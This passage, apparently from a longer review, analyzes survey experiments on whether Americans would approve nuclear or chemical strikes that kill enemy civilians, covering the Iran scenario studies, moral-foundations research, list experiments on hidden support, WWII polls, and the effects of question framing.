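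Two other groups' answers make a fixed value still less plausible. These groups read that the strike would reduce American losses from 20,000 to 12,000. This saves 8,000 soldiers, as does a reduction from 8,000 to zero, so anyone with a constant exchange rate should have found the two strikes equally attractive. But support was lower when 12,000 soldiers would still die. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a psychological model of choice in which each additional death matters less as the total grows. Saving 8,000 soldiers therefore feels more valuable when it brings the toll to zero than when 12,000 others still die.

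Support for the strikes was far lower than in 2015. About 70% of all choices were for the ground war. Half the group chose the smaller strike when 40,000 soldiers were at stake, compared with 55.6% in 2015, when 20,000 were at stake. The drop may reflect a different sample, since the 2024 respondents were Prolific volunteers, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and an average age of 41. Opinion may also have changed in nine years, and the design can't separate these explanations. Both surveys predate the American and Israeli war against Iran. Smeltz and El Baz (2026) report in *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* that 68% of Americans in July 2026 thought the war's costs had outweighed its benefits. A story about invading Iran might therefore not get the same answers now.

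### Turning down a peace deal

The peace deal let respondents spare both soldiers and civilians, whereas the earlier options sacrificed one or the other. Under its terms, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Sagan and Valentino modeled the deal on the end of the war with Japan, when Truman signaled that the emperor could stay on his throne and would not face trial.

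The deal was the choice of 41.1% of respondents, while 40.3% still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. The remaining 18.6% presumably chose the invasion. Sagan and Valentino conclude that the 40.3% were motivated by something other than a comparison of American and Iranian lives, because the deal would have saved the soldiers without killing anyone in Mashhad. Preble, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes their choice to a strong desire for vengeance.

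Vengeance surely played a part, but respondents also had a defensible reason to reject the deal. In the story, the war began because Iran had broken an agreement, so a respondent who doubted that Khamenei would give up power might have expected another war in a few years, with more American deaths. To isolate the effect of vengeance, the experiment would have needed a version in which the deal was certain to hold.

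The deal also reduced support for the strike by about 15 points compared with the version that offered only the strike and the invasion. So roughly a quarter of those who chose the nuclear strike over the invasion would probably have taken an option that killed nobody. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later repeated the experiment with 2,500 people, and OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that attitudes looked more nuanced when respondents did not have to choose between two unacceptable options.

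### Who approves

According to The Journalist's Resource's breakdown of the 2015 survey, 69.5% of Republicans supported the airstrikes, compared with 48.4% of Democrats. Support was 70.5% among people aged 60 and over and 51.6% among younger people. The widest gap was between people who approve of the death penalty (67.3%) and people who oppose it (31.5%). Race, education and gender made no significant difference.

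Sagan and Valentino think retribution explains the 36-point gap linked to views on the death penalty. Asked for their reasons, most supporters of the strike mentioned saving American lives or ending the war quickly, but some wrote that the Iranians deserved it, and one wanted to "kill the cockroaches". A large majority of those who favored nuclear use said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility for the attack because they had not overthrown their government. It isn't clear whether people approve of the strike because they blame its victims, or look for someone to blame after deciding to approve. Sagan describes the blame as retrospective, a way for people to rationalize the killing.

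Older polls suggest that support for retribution depends heavily on how recent the injury is. Preble notes that in November 1945, 22.7% of Americans wished that Truman had quickly used many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. By 2015 only 2.9% did. In the same year, reading a few paragraphs about a fictional Iranian attack that had just killed thousands of Americans brought back some of that anger. But Iran struck first in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how much of the approval depended on that. Preble doubts that people would support a preventive nuclear attack as much.

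Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) followed up on the death-penalty result in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*. They found that support for killing enemy civilians rose sharply with the number of punitive domestic policies a person favored, including harsh treatment of immigrants and of women seeking abortions. They connect this with Alan Fiske and Tage Rai's theory that people generally commit violence because they believe it is right. On this account, supporters of the strike see its victims as blameworthy, so they think harming them is just.

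For the 2024 surveys, the researchers made an index of eight punitive views. For example, a respondent scored a point for supporting the death penalty, believing in Hell, thinking that some people deserve to suffer, or wanting to close the southern border to illegal immigration. The table shows the share who chose the strike that killed 100,000 people, with the number of respondents in brackets.

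| Punitive views held | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9.9% (353) | 23.1% (13) |
| 2 to 4 | 33.3% (204) | 37.8% (180) |
| 5 to 8 | 46.7% (45) | 46.9% (382) |
| All | 20.6% (602) | 43.5% (575) |

Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to choose the strike, but Democrats and Republicans with similar scores mostly gave similar answers. The 23.1% figure comes from only three people. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that psychological differences explain the gap between the parties.

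That goes further than the evidence allows, since the researchers themselves concede that the eight items overlap with party identity.

The parties disagree most on issues such as abortion, guns, border control and Confederate monuments, so Democrats and Republicans who agree on them differ in little except their party label. Comparing them also depends on people who are unusual in their own party, since only 2.2% of Republicans had low scores and only 7.7% of Democrats had high ones.

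The results for women surprised the researchers more. Women are generally less willing than men to support wars, but in the 2024 surveys they were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike in all ten groups where the strike would save every soldier at risk. Where the story gave no figure for American deaths, men were more supportive. Sagan had suggested after the 2015 survey that women's protective instincts lead them both to oppose wars and to want to rescue soldiers already fighting one. The 2024 results fit his explanation well, although women who chose the strike were more likely than men who chose it to describe their preference as slight.

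### Moral reasons for a nuclear strike

*Greater Goods* (Rathbun and Stein 2020) argues that people can have moral reasons to approve of using weapons of mass destruction, whereas research on the taboo tends to treat refusal as the moral answer and approval as cold calculation. Someone who judges a strike by its consequences may count every life equally, rather than favor her own country, and approve because the strike kills fewer people than the alternative. Someone who follows moral obligations may also approve of using these weapons, because some obligations favor using them.

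Moral psychologists distinguish values that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, from "binding" values that hold a group together, such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Rathbun and Stein found that people who valued loyalty, deferred to authority and believed in retribution were more likely to support nuclear use. People with these values can feel obliged to approve of it. *Just business?* re-analyzes their data, which concern nuclear strikes on terrorists, and finds that moral condemnation of the enemy accounts for much of the link between these values and support for a strike. People with strong binding values condemned the enemy more, and people who condemned the enemy more were more willing to use nuclear weapons. Like the answers about blame, this is a correlation, and people could be condemning the enemy partly because they want to strike.

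This finding matters because supporters who are only weighing lives should come to favor restraint if a strike would save fewer soldiers or kill more civilians, but those who think the enemy deserves to suffer may not. In 2024, about one in eight of the people who chose a nuclear strike from the full set of options chose to kill 2 million people, although the story gave no sign that this would save more soldiers than killing 100,000.

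*How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes* (Smetana and Vranka, 2021) reports two experiments on how moral values interact with the type of weapon and with information about deaths on each side. The public was more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear or conventional ones. People can therefore object to one type of weapon in particular, which makes it harder to explain their tolerance of nuclear strikes as indifference to the type of weapon.

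### A missing norm or two norms in conflict

Sagan and Valentino conclude that most Americans have not internalized either the nuclear taboo or a strong norm of noncombatant immunity. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, their later exchange with Carpenter and Montgomery, they limit the claim to cases where an enemy has provoked the United States and soldiers' lives are at stake, and call the commitment to noncombatant immunity "shallow". Sagan and Valentino have since run similar experiments with Janina Dill in Britain, France and Israel.

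Before the Iran experiment, Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, offered a different explanation for such results. He starts from what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits. Most parents would be outraged by an offer of money for their child. But a parent who can save only one of her two children from a fire has to give up something priceless either way. She will agonize over the choice, and making it doesn't mean she didn't love the other child. Psychologists call this kind of choice tragic. Dolan argues that a weapons taboo can stop constraining people when it conflicts with another protected value, such as a duty to protect their own soldiers.

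One of Dolan's cases is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War. In 1945 Marshall hoped to save American lives and was willing to consider using gas against Japanese troops holding out in the Pacific. If Dolan is right, Marshall could ignore neither the taboo on gas nor his obligation to protect American soldiers.

Several results fit this account. Only about one respondent in seven chose a nuclear strike when the story mentioned no American deaths, so most people rejected it when nothing they valued as much was at stake. Some who approved were unhappy about it, and one wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way." About 65% of those who supported a strike considered it important that their choice was justified and virtuous, only slightly fewer than the roughly 70% of those who chose the ground war both times.

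Other results do not fit the idea that respondents faced a tragic choice. People facing a tragic choice should be relieved to find a way out, yet as many respondents preferred the strike as preferred the peace deal. Those who chose to kill 2 million people when killing 100,000 would have been enough were not torn between two duties. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, which is hard to call a tragic choice because leaders accept losses of that size in many wars without feeling that they have betrayed anyone.

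The public probably contains both kinds of people, along with a large group who refuse the strike however many soldiers the researchers say it would save. The experiments don't show how large each group is, because they record what people choose and only occasionally how hard they found the choice. A researcher could learn more by giving everyone a certain and honorable way to save the soldiers, then counting those who still wanted to bomb the city.

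Under either explanation, a ban fails to stop the strike once soldiers are dying, but a leader has to persuade the public first only if people object to killing enemy civilians. Even then, he doesn't need to convince them that the ban is mistaken, only that keeping it would mean abandoning their own side and that there is no third option.

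## Whether chemical weapons are more strongly rejected than nuclear ones

Most experiments on nuclear weapons offer a conventional strike as the alternative. Comparing nuclear with chemical weapons is also useful because the law is stricter on chemical weapons. The United States and Britain have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to use or possess chemical weapons, but both keep nuclear arsenals and say they might use them in some circumstances. If a treaty makes people reject a weapon, they should object more to chemical weapons. If people care mainly about how much a weapon destroys, they should object more to nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful.

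Two experiments have tested whether people are more averse to chemical or nuclear strikes, with opposite results. *The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) found that Americans and Britons were more averse to chemical strikes, while *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) found that Americans were more averse to nuclear ones.

### A war in Korea

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf recruited 2,350 adults through Prolific in the spring of 2021, about half in each country. In their story, North Korea has invaded South Korea, and a coalition led by the United States and Britain has driven it back. American air strikes have destroyed the North's nuclear warheads, chemical stockpiles and ballistic missiles, so it cannot retaliate with weapons of mass destruction. The coalition has sent 175,000 troops to topple the government in Pyongyang, but they are advancing slowly and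 suffering heavy losses. Their commander proposes conventional bombing, nuclear strikes or chemical strikes, depending on the version, to make the North Korean army capitulate without sending more soldiers.

In the story, the commander also expects the strikes to work. Without this detail, respondents might reject gas simply because they thought it would be ineffective. The estimate of civilian deaths varied too. Three groups read that 25,000 to 40,000, 50,000 to 80,000, or 100,000 to 160,000 North Koreans would die, and a fourth got no estimate.

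The researchers kept the 2,138 people who passed simple attention checks. Approval was 43% for the bombing campaign, 21% for the nuclear strikes and 14% for the chemical strikes. With roughly 700 people in each group, the 7-point gap between nuclear and chemical strikes has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real but could be as small as 3. The gap between conventional bombing and nuclear strikes was about three times as large, at 22 points.

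The order was the same in both countries, although Britons approved less of nuclear and chemical strikes than Americans did. Smetana and colleagues suggest that the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, may have hardened British attitudes to chemical weapons, but they admit having no evidence for this.

Respondents expected the nuclear strikes to kill more civilians than the chemical ones, which rules out the explanation that people reject gas because they overestimate how many it kills. The stated death toll also made no detectable difference to approval of any of the strikes, even when it quadrupled. Belief in retribution was linked to approval about as strongly for all three weapons, so there is no sign that people wanted the more horrible weapon as a punishment.

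Smetana and Vranka's earlier experiments also found more aversion to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones. *A Comparative Experimental Study of Nuclear and Chemical Weapons "Taboos"* (2021), also from Charles University, reports the same result in a representative sample of Americans. When Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel which way of killing people was the most terrifying, nerve gas came ahead of a nuclear bomb in all four countries. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, reports that British parliamentarians' answers differ substantially from the public's.

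### Rogue states and modern powers

It is unclear why people object more to chemical weapons when they believe nuclear weapons kill more civilians. Michael Mandelbaum, an American scholar of foreign policy, has argued that the aversion to poison may be inborn. To find out what people think of each weapon, Smetana and colleagues gave 596 new respondents, half American and half British, a similar story in which the commander is considering both nuclear and chemical strikes. They then asked ten questions comparing the two.

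On most moral questions, respondents judged nuclear and chemical strikes about the same, and majorities said the two would be equally unethical and equally repugnant. Most also saw no difference in how seriously the strikes would breach international law, how dangerous a precedent they would set, or how strongly allies would condemn them. Those who did see a difference on these three questions were more likely to say that nuclear strikes would be worse.

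Answers differed much more on the question of who uses these weapons. More than twice as many people associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, although North Korea and Iran are notorious mainly for their nuclear programs. A majority connected chemical weapons with terrorism. 60% associated nuclear weapons more strongly with modern, powerful countries, while only 6% said this of chemical weapons. Smetana and colleagues infer that using gas conflicts with people's idea of what kind of country they live in, because they associate gas with dictators and terrorists but can imagine a great power launching a nuclear strike, even if they think it would be terrible.

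This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Different people answered these questions and judged the strikes, so the researchers could not check whether those who associate gas with rogue states are also the ones who reject it. People may also make that association mostly because they accurately remember the news. Syria's government had used gas repeatedly in the preceding decade, while no country had used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

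The answers about law fit poorly with the idea that treaties create taboos by telling the public what is forbidden. Both countries have accepted a treaty ban on chemical weapons but not on nuclear ones, yet respondents were more likely to think that nuclear strikes would be the worse breach of the law. The chemical treaty may still have influenced them indirectly. It led most governments to give up their stocks, which left chemical weapons mainly with governments that break rules, and this may have given the weapons the reputation that respondents reported.

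### Support that people hide

The 14% figure is reliable only if respondents answered honestly. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) distinguishes sincere norm-holders, who privately oppose using such weapons, from insincere ones, who privately support using them but say otherwise because they fear disapproval. An ordinary survey cannot separate the two groups, because both say they are opposed.

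The three political scientists used a list experiment, a method that researchers also use to study racism and vote buying. It lets people reveal an embarrassing opinion without anyone knowing that they hold it. One randomly chosen group reads a list of ordinary statements and reports only how many it agrees with, not which ones. Another group gets the same list with the sensitive statement added. Since random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, the added statement should account for any difference in their average counts:

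estimated support = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

In an invented example, 500 people read four statements about taxes, schools, roads and parks, and agree with 2.10 of them on average. Another 500 read the same four plus "The United States should be willing to use chemical weapons in war", and agree with 2.32 on average. The difference is 0.22, so about 22% of people support using chemical weapons. If only 8% say so when an interviewer asks directly, about 14% are hiding their support.

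This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because people's opinions on taxes and parks add noise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The 22% could therefore be anything from about 9% to 35%. The researchers would need 5,000 people in each group to bring the margin of error down to 4 points.

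The method also assumes that the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people count honestly. Someone who agrees with all five statements on the longer list reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so a good list includes statements that few people would all accept. Careless answers also distort the estimate. A person who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and so adds half as much to the difference as someone who agrees with the sensitive statement.

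Blair and colleagues ran three list experiments and estimated that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstate their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. In a summary republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they estimate that about a quarter of Americans support using chemical weapons in war: about 10% say so openly and about 15% hide it. They asked about use in general rather than in a scenario where gas saves soldiers or wins a battle. They expect approval could be higher against an enemy whom some Americans regard as outsiders, such as Muslims.

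Hidden support on this scale makes the Korean ranking less certain. If another 10 to 17% of respondents secretly approved of the chemical strikes, true approval would be 24 to 31%, more than the 21% who openly approved of the nuclear strikes. The gap in open approval was only 7 points, and part of it could reflect what people feel able to admit. The true order isn't necessarily reversed, though, because people may also hide support for nuclear strikes, and the surveys asked different questions.

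People who hide their support for gas have not internalized the norm against it, but they know it exists and expect others to enforce it, so whether the norm is weak depends on what one wants from it. The researchers contrast this concealment with the First World War, when Germany admitted to using gas and argued that it was more humane than other weapons. They also note that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, publicly called the use of chemical weapons a crime while his government was using them, so he evidently saw value in appearing to respect the norm.

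A norm that relies on embarrassment can also weaken quickly. The economist Timur Kuran argued in the 1990s that revolutions come as a surprise because people hide their dislike of a regime until enough others show theirs. Blair and colleagues worry that a shock like the September 11 attacks could have a similar effect, and they point out that voters who hide their opinions can still act on them in a secret ballot.

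### Six weapons in one experiment

Allison, Herzog and Sukin used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an option at once and estimates how much each one matters. Market researchers use the same approach to learn whether car buyers care more about price or fuel consumption.

In January 2023 they recruited 1,046 Americans through Prolific. In the story, Japan is in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the American military is considering an attack on a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships. A computer randomly chose four features of each proposed strike:

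- The factory was Chinese or Russian.
- The weapon was nuclear, chemical, biological, conventional, a cluster munition or a cyberattack.
- The chance of destroying the factory was 95% or 65%.
- The attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Respondents saw two strikes side by side, rated each on a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, and then chose one. Each respondent did this ten times, which produced about 20,000 ratings.

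The features can be combined in 2 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 72 ways. An ordinary survey experiment with a separate group for each combination would have had about 15 people per group, far too few for reliable comparisons. The conjoint design avoids this because the computer draws each feature independently, so the nuclear strikes have, on average, the same mix of targets, odds and death tolls as the conventional strikes. The average effect of the nuclear weapon is therefore the mean approval of nuclear strikes minus the mean approval of conventional ones. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect, meaning the effect of changing one component, averaged over everything else that varied.

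The table gives this effect for each weapon compared with a conventional strike, in points on the five-point scale. The last two columns show how the effect changes with the death toll, and are calculated from Allison and colleagues' published regression results.

| Weapon | All strikes | Strikes that kill "some" people | Strikes that kill "a massive amount of" people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
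| Cluster munitions | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Chemical | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.59 |
| Biological | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.57 |
| Nuclear | −0.91 | −1.11 | −0.70 |

On average, respondents "somewhat disapproved" of nuclear strikes and were close to neutral about conventional ones. They treated cluster munitions, which most countries but not the United States have banned, more like ordinary weapons than like gas. Cyberattacks rated slightly above conventional strikes overall on this scale, but the difference could be due to chance.

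Respondents' ratings suggest that the type of weapon influenced them more than the number of deaths, although Allison and colleagues conclude that deaths mattered most. Going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points on average, less than switching from a conventional weapon to any of the three weapons of mass destruction. The comparison is a little unfair, since a larger range of death tolls might have produced a larger effect, but it's hard to go much beyond "a massive amount". Respondents did say that deaths mattered more, with 71.4% calling casualties very important to their decision and 57.6% saying this of the weapon, but they may have thought that they ought to care most about deaths.

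Whether the factory was Chinese or Russian made almost no difference. The chance of success mattered, but less than the weapon or the death toll. Raising it from 65% to 95% added 0.18 points overall, a fifth of what the nuclear label subtracted. The increase was 0.15 points for nuclear strikes and 0.27 for conventional ones. This difference fits a taboo, because people who reject a weapon on principle give it little credit for working well.

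### How to read the forced choices

When respondents had to choose, they picked the nuclear strike 32.7% of the time. If the weapon had made no difference to them, the figure would have been 50%. The 32.7% is a share of choices, so it doesn't mean that a third of Americans favor nuclear strikes. The figure would be the same if every respondent had picked the nuclear strike about a third of the time.

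The one-third figure also doesn't mean that a third of the choices broke a taboo. Respondents could not refuse both strikes, and the alternative to a nuclear strike was sometimes chemical or biological. People who abhorred nuclear, chemical and biological weapons equally, and always picked something else when they could, would still choose the nuclear strike 25% of the time if the computer drew all six weapons equally often. Half the time, the alternative would also be one of those three weapons, so they would have no acceptable option and would split evenly. The observed figure is only about 8 points higher than 25%.

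In pairs where the nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and the non-nuclear strike had 65%, respondents still chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. In the 2013 experiment, about half chose the nuclear strike when its advantage was smaller, at 20 points.

The 76% means that people chose the nuclear strike less often when it had better odds (24%) than they did in general (32.7%), probably because the alternatives were different. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, written by the same three researchers for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes the alternative behind the 76% as a conventional strike. The general figure includes pairs in which the alternative was chemical or biological weapons, which would have made the nuclear strike look better.

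Allison and colleagues offer several reasons why support was lower than in 2013. Respondents saw a wider range of alternatives, the nuclear strike was sometimes the less effective one, and the enemy had nuclear weapons of its own. The stakes were also lower for Americans, since a failed strike would leave a foreign munitions factory standing, whereas in 2013 it could have led to a nuclear attack on the United States. Giving up 30 points of reliability matters much less when the stakes are lower, so the two results may well come from people with the same attitudes.

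Respondents made similar sacrifices to avoid deaths. They were 23 points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance. In the Korean experiment, by contrast, approval hardly changed when the death toll quadrupled. Each Korean respondent saw only one estimate, and few people know whether 50,000 deaths is many for a war of that kind. Respondents in this experiment didn't need to know that, because they could compare "some" deaths directly with "a massive amount".

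### Why the rankings conflict

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that people distinguish sharply between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and much less sharply between nuclear and chemical ones. In the 2026 experiment, approval of nuclear and chemical strikes differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small, while the differences between weapons of mass destruction and other weapons mostly exceeded 0.5. With so small a gap, a fairly modest change in the story could reverse which of the two people reject more strongly.

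Nationality can't explain the reversal, because the Americans in the Korean experiment also approved less of gas. Retaliation may explain it better. North Korea had lost its nuclear and chemical weapons before the coalition considered using its own, whereas China and Russia could have answered a nuclear strike with another. Allison and colleagues doubt that expected retaliation drives people's aversion, since respondents thought a significant counterattack about equally likely after conventional strikes (87.1%) and chemical ones (87.6%), and more likely after a biological attack than after a nuclear one. But they asked only whether the enemy would strike back, not how badly. Someone who expected missiles to hit a naval base in one case and Los Angeles in the other would answer yes to both.

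The death toll also accounts for some of the difference. The Korean strikes would kill tens of thousands of civilians, which most people would call a massive number. In the East China Sea experiment, the extra penalty for nuclear over chemical weapons was 0.28 points when the strike killed "some" people and only 0.11 when it killed "a massive amount". Perhaps respondents did not believe that a nuclear weapon would kill only some people, and rated it lower because they expected more deaths. Ratings of nuclear strikes were also already near the bottom of the scale, which left them less room to fall. Either way, the two studies' results are closer when the levels of destruction are similar, though respondents in the East China Sea experiment still penalized nuclear weapons more than chemical ones.

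The studies also differed in how respondents learned about the weapons. Allison and colleagues gave everyone a short description of all six types and then showed two strikes together. In the main Korean experiment, each person read about a single weapon. Smetana and colleagues note that people tend to think about nuclear war in the abstract, while television had recently shown them victims of gas attacks in Syria. Describing what a nuclear explosion does might correct this imbalance. Their follow-up somewhat supports this idea, because people who compared the two weapons directly saw little moral difference between them and, if anything, considered nuclear use the more serious violation of the law.

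Allison and colleagues emphasize that they did not remind respondents of rogue states. The Korean story did center on one, and an American who associates gas with North Korea might be especially reluctant to use it there. But the story mentioned North Korea's nuclear warheads as well as its chemical stockpiles, so the reminder applied to both kinds of weapon.

Events between the surveys may also have mattered. The Korean data come from 2021. By January 2023, Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats, and a December 2022 survey had found that 69% of Americans were anxious about a possible nuclear war. By then, people may have been less inclined to see nuclear weapons as a sign of a respectable power.

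Neither survey varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The risk of retaliation seems likely to have contributed most, because it gives people a reason to fear nuclear use in particular. If so, the 2026 ranking partly reflects caution about retaliation. The Korean survey removed that risk, so its ranking comes closer to measuring distaste for the weapons themselves.

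### Gas and the war against Japan

In the last year of the Second World War, Gallup asked Americans whether they would approve of using poison gas against the Japanese if it would shorten the war. According to the National WWII Museum, 75% disapproved in September 1944, 65% in March 1945 and 54% in June. During those nine months the United States fought the battles of Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and nearly 12,500 Americans died at Okinawa alone.

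The trend resembles Sagan and Valentino's finding that, in a hypothetical war with Iran, many people accepted a forbidden act to save their own soldiers. But here a majority still opposed using gas after the losses at Okinawa, with an invasion of Japan ahead. Time magazine reported that military thinkers mostly agreed gas would save Allied lives if troops poured it into the enemy's cave defenses, so the public had heard that not using it would mean more Allied deaths.

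People opposed using gas for different reasons. Many remembered pictures of mustard gas victims from the First World War, some feared that Japan would retaliate with gas, and others agreed with President Roosevelt that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons. Roosevelt's phrase is close to the explanation that Smetana and colleagues gave almost eighty years later, that people reject gas because they don't want to be grouped with those who use it. The museum attributes America's restraint partly to public opinion, but also to tactically unsound plans for using gas.

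Two months after 54% had rejected using gas, 85% told Gallup that they approved of the atomic bombings. But the gas question was about a weapon that might not be used and might not work, whereas the war was already won when Gallup asked about the bomb, so the gap doesn't prove that Americans minded gas more than nuclear weapons from the beginning. If the United States had used gas in July and Japan had surrendered in August, many of the 54% would probably have approved of it afterwards.

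*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) gives clearer evidence from the same war of what people thought the rule was. It analyzes a declassified 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, but only 24% wanted the United States to use them first, and the other 67% would have used them only in retaliation. The 24% is close to civilian approval that September, which was at most 25%. Most of these soldiers thought their country should not use gas first, which is a weaker objection than revulsion at the weapon itself.

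The army had exposed some of the soldiers to tear gas in training. They were less willing than the others to use chemical weapons against Japan, even though gas was supposed to save the lives of soldiers like them.

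## How much the results depend on the way questions are asked

The soldiers in Hawaii who had breathed tear gas in training knew a little about what a gas attack is like. Hardly anyone who answers a survey about nuclear weapons has similar experience, and the invented news stories usually give the number of people a strike would kill without describing how they would die. Critics think this omission inflates approval, and they also question other parts of the design. Several have rerun the experiment with part of the questionnaire changed.

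### Describing what happens to the victims

In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, the political scientists Koch and Wells suspect that many Americans imagine nuclear weapons kill quickly and painlessly. One of their respondents chose a nuclear strike to spare people a lingering death from cruise missiles. In 2018 they ran an experiment with YouGov in which the United States could use nuclear or conventional weapons against an enemy country's nuclear weapons facility. The country was still trying to develop weapons that might someday threaten the United States.

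One group read nothing about the aftermath, another read what each kind of strike would do to the attacked city's buildings and surroundings, and a third read what it would do to the city's civilians. Of those who read nothing, 22% chose the nuclear strike and 67% would have approved if the president had ordered it. Of those who read about the harm to civilians, 14% chose it and 35% would have approved.

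The description therefore lowered preference by 8 points but approval by 32. At least 45% of the group that read nothing would have approved of a nuclear strike they would not have chosen, compared with at least 21% of those who read about the victims. Approval of this kind was the hardest result to reconcile with a taboo in the Syrian experiment, and here much of it disappeared after people read about burns and radiation. People who leave the decision to the president may do so partly because they haven't pictured the effects of a strike.

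A description had this effect, but raising the death toll in the 2015 Iran experiment had not. That difference fits Slovic's idea of psychic numbing, although no American soldiers were dying in Koch and Wells's story, so respondents had less to weigh against the suffering.

These results do not show that the taboo is strong, because someone who held it would refuse the strike without reading about the injuries. People who change their minds after learning how the victims suffer are judging the strike by its consequences or by what it does to civilians. The share of well-informed people who would approve is probably lower than the original experiments suggested, but this experiment gives no reason to doubt their conclusions about how people decide.

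The public might not be well informed in a real crisis. Koch and Wells recall that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, played down reports of radiation sickness after Hiroshima and told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation sickness was a pleasant way to die. He feared that public outrage would make the weapon unusable, and these survey results suggest he had reason to.

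### Asking about law and ethics first

In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery re-ran the Iran experiment with new versions of the questions. One version let respondents say in their own words what the United States should do, instead of making them choose between bombing the city and continuing the ground war. Most rejected both options and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Many could not believe that anyone would propose bombing a civilian city, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches.

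Carpenter calls this open question the most neutral one possible. It is certainly more neutral than a choice between two bad options. The peace deal in one version of the original experiment had already drawn some people away from the strike. But an open question lets people avoid the dilemma. Someone who proposes withdrawal doesn't have to say whether she would still oppose the bombing if the president ruled withdrawal out. The open answers show what people would like their government to do, while the forced choice comes closer to showing how they would react once a government had announced that only two options remained.

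Carpenter and Montgomery also had some respondents think about law or ethics before reading the question about the strike. These people were much less likely to approve of it, whether or not they knew the law or agreed with the norm against attacking civilians. Over 80% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike, and so were those familiar with the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians and prisoners in war. These last two results are only correlations, and people familiar with the Geneva Conventions probably differ from others in many other ways.

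The prompt could have reminded people of a norm they already held. It could also have made them embarrassed to approve of bombing a city just after considering whether civilians are legitimate targets. The difference may not matter much in practice, since opponents of a real strike would try to do both. As Montgomery put it, "norms matter when they are invoked." A norm that influences people mainly after someone mentions it is shallow, but it is still a norm, and its influence depends on whether generals, journalists and members of Congress bring it up.

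Question order also has an effect in the other direction. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020) asked some people whether bombing civilians was legal before they read the Iran story, and others afterwards. Those asked afterwards were much more likely to call it legal. Some may have adjusted their view of the law to suit the answer they had just given. Others may have reasonably assumed from the story that the Joint Chiefs would not offer the president a war crime as an option. The same researchers found that telling people about earlier survey results can increase their support for war crimes, so news coverage of these experiments could slightly increase the support they measure.

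### Arguments that survive a reply

A weakness of all these tests is that respondents get new information and nobody argues against it. In a public debate, if one side cited the Geneva Conventions, the other would point to the soldiers who will die without the strike. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tried to reproduce such a debate by pairing arguments for nuclear use with arguments against it. An early notice of the project, the Mershon Center's *Atomic Primes and Counter-Primes* (2020), mentions information about environmental damage, the age and gender of the victims, and the legality of the strike.

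CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that an argument changes someone's mind only if it is new to her, seems relevant to the situation, and remains convincing after she has heard the reply. Most arguments had only small effects, and counter-arguments largely cancelled them. Legal and moral arguments reduced support for a nuclear strike much less than the warning that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That warning continued to reduce support even after people had heard the counter-arguments.

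The experimenters' answer to Carpenter and Montgomery is, in effect, that a question about ethics can reduce approval a good deal when nothing contradicts it, but much less when something does. The same reasoning applies to the original stories, in which a military report lays out the advantages of the strike and no one speaks against it. If the reasoning is right, those stories presumably exaggerate how far people can be moved towards supporting a strike.

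The success of the precedent argument also shows that reminding people of the record of non-use can sway them. They evidently find that record worth protecting once somebody explains how losing it could harm them, which fits the reasons that opponents of the strike gave in the Syrian experiment.

Researchers can also reduce the influence of any one story by varying many of its features at once, as Allison and colleagues did with their six weapons. Bowen, Goldfien and Graham (2023) took a similar approach. *Nuclear Shibboleths* cites their study among several in which support for nuclear use declined and moral considerations became more prominent, especially when participants learned about the disadvantages of using nuclear weapons.

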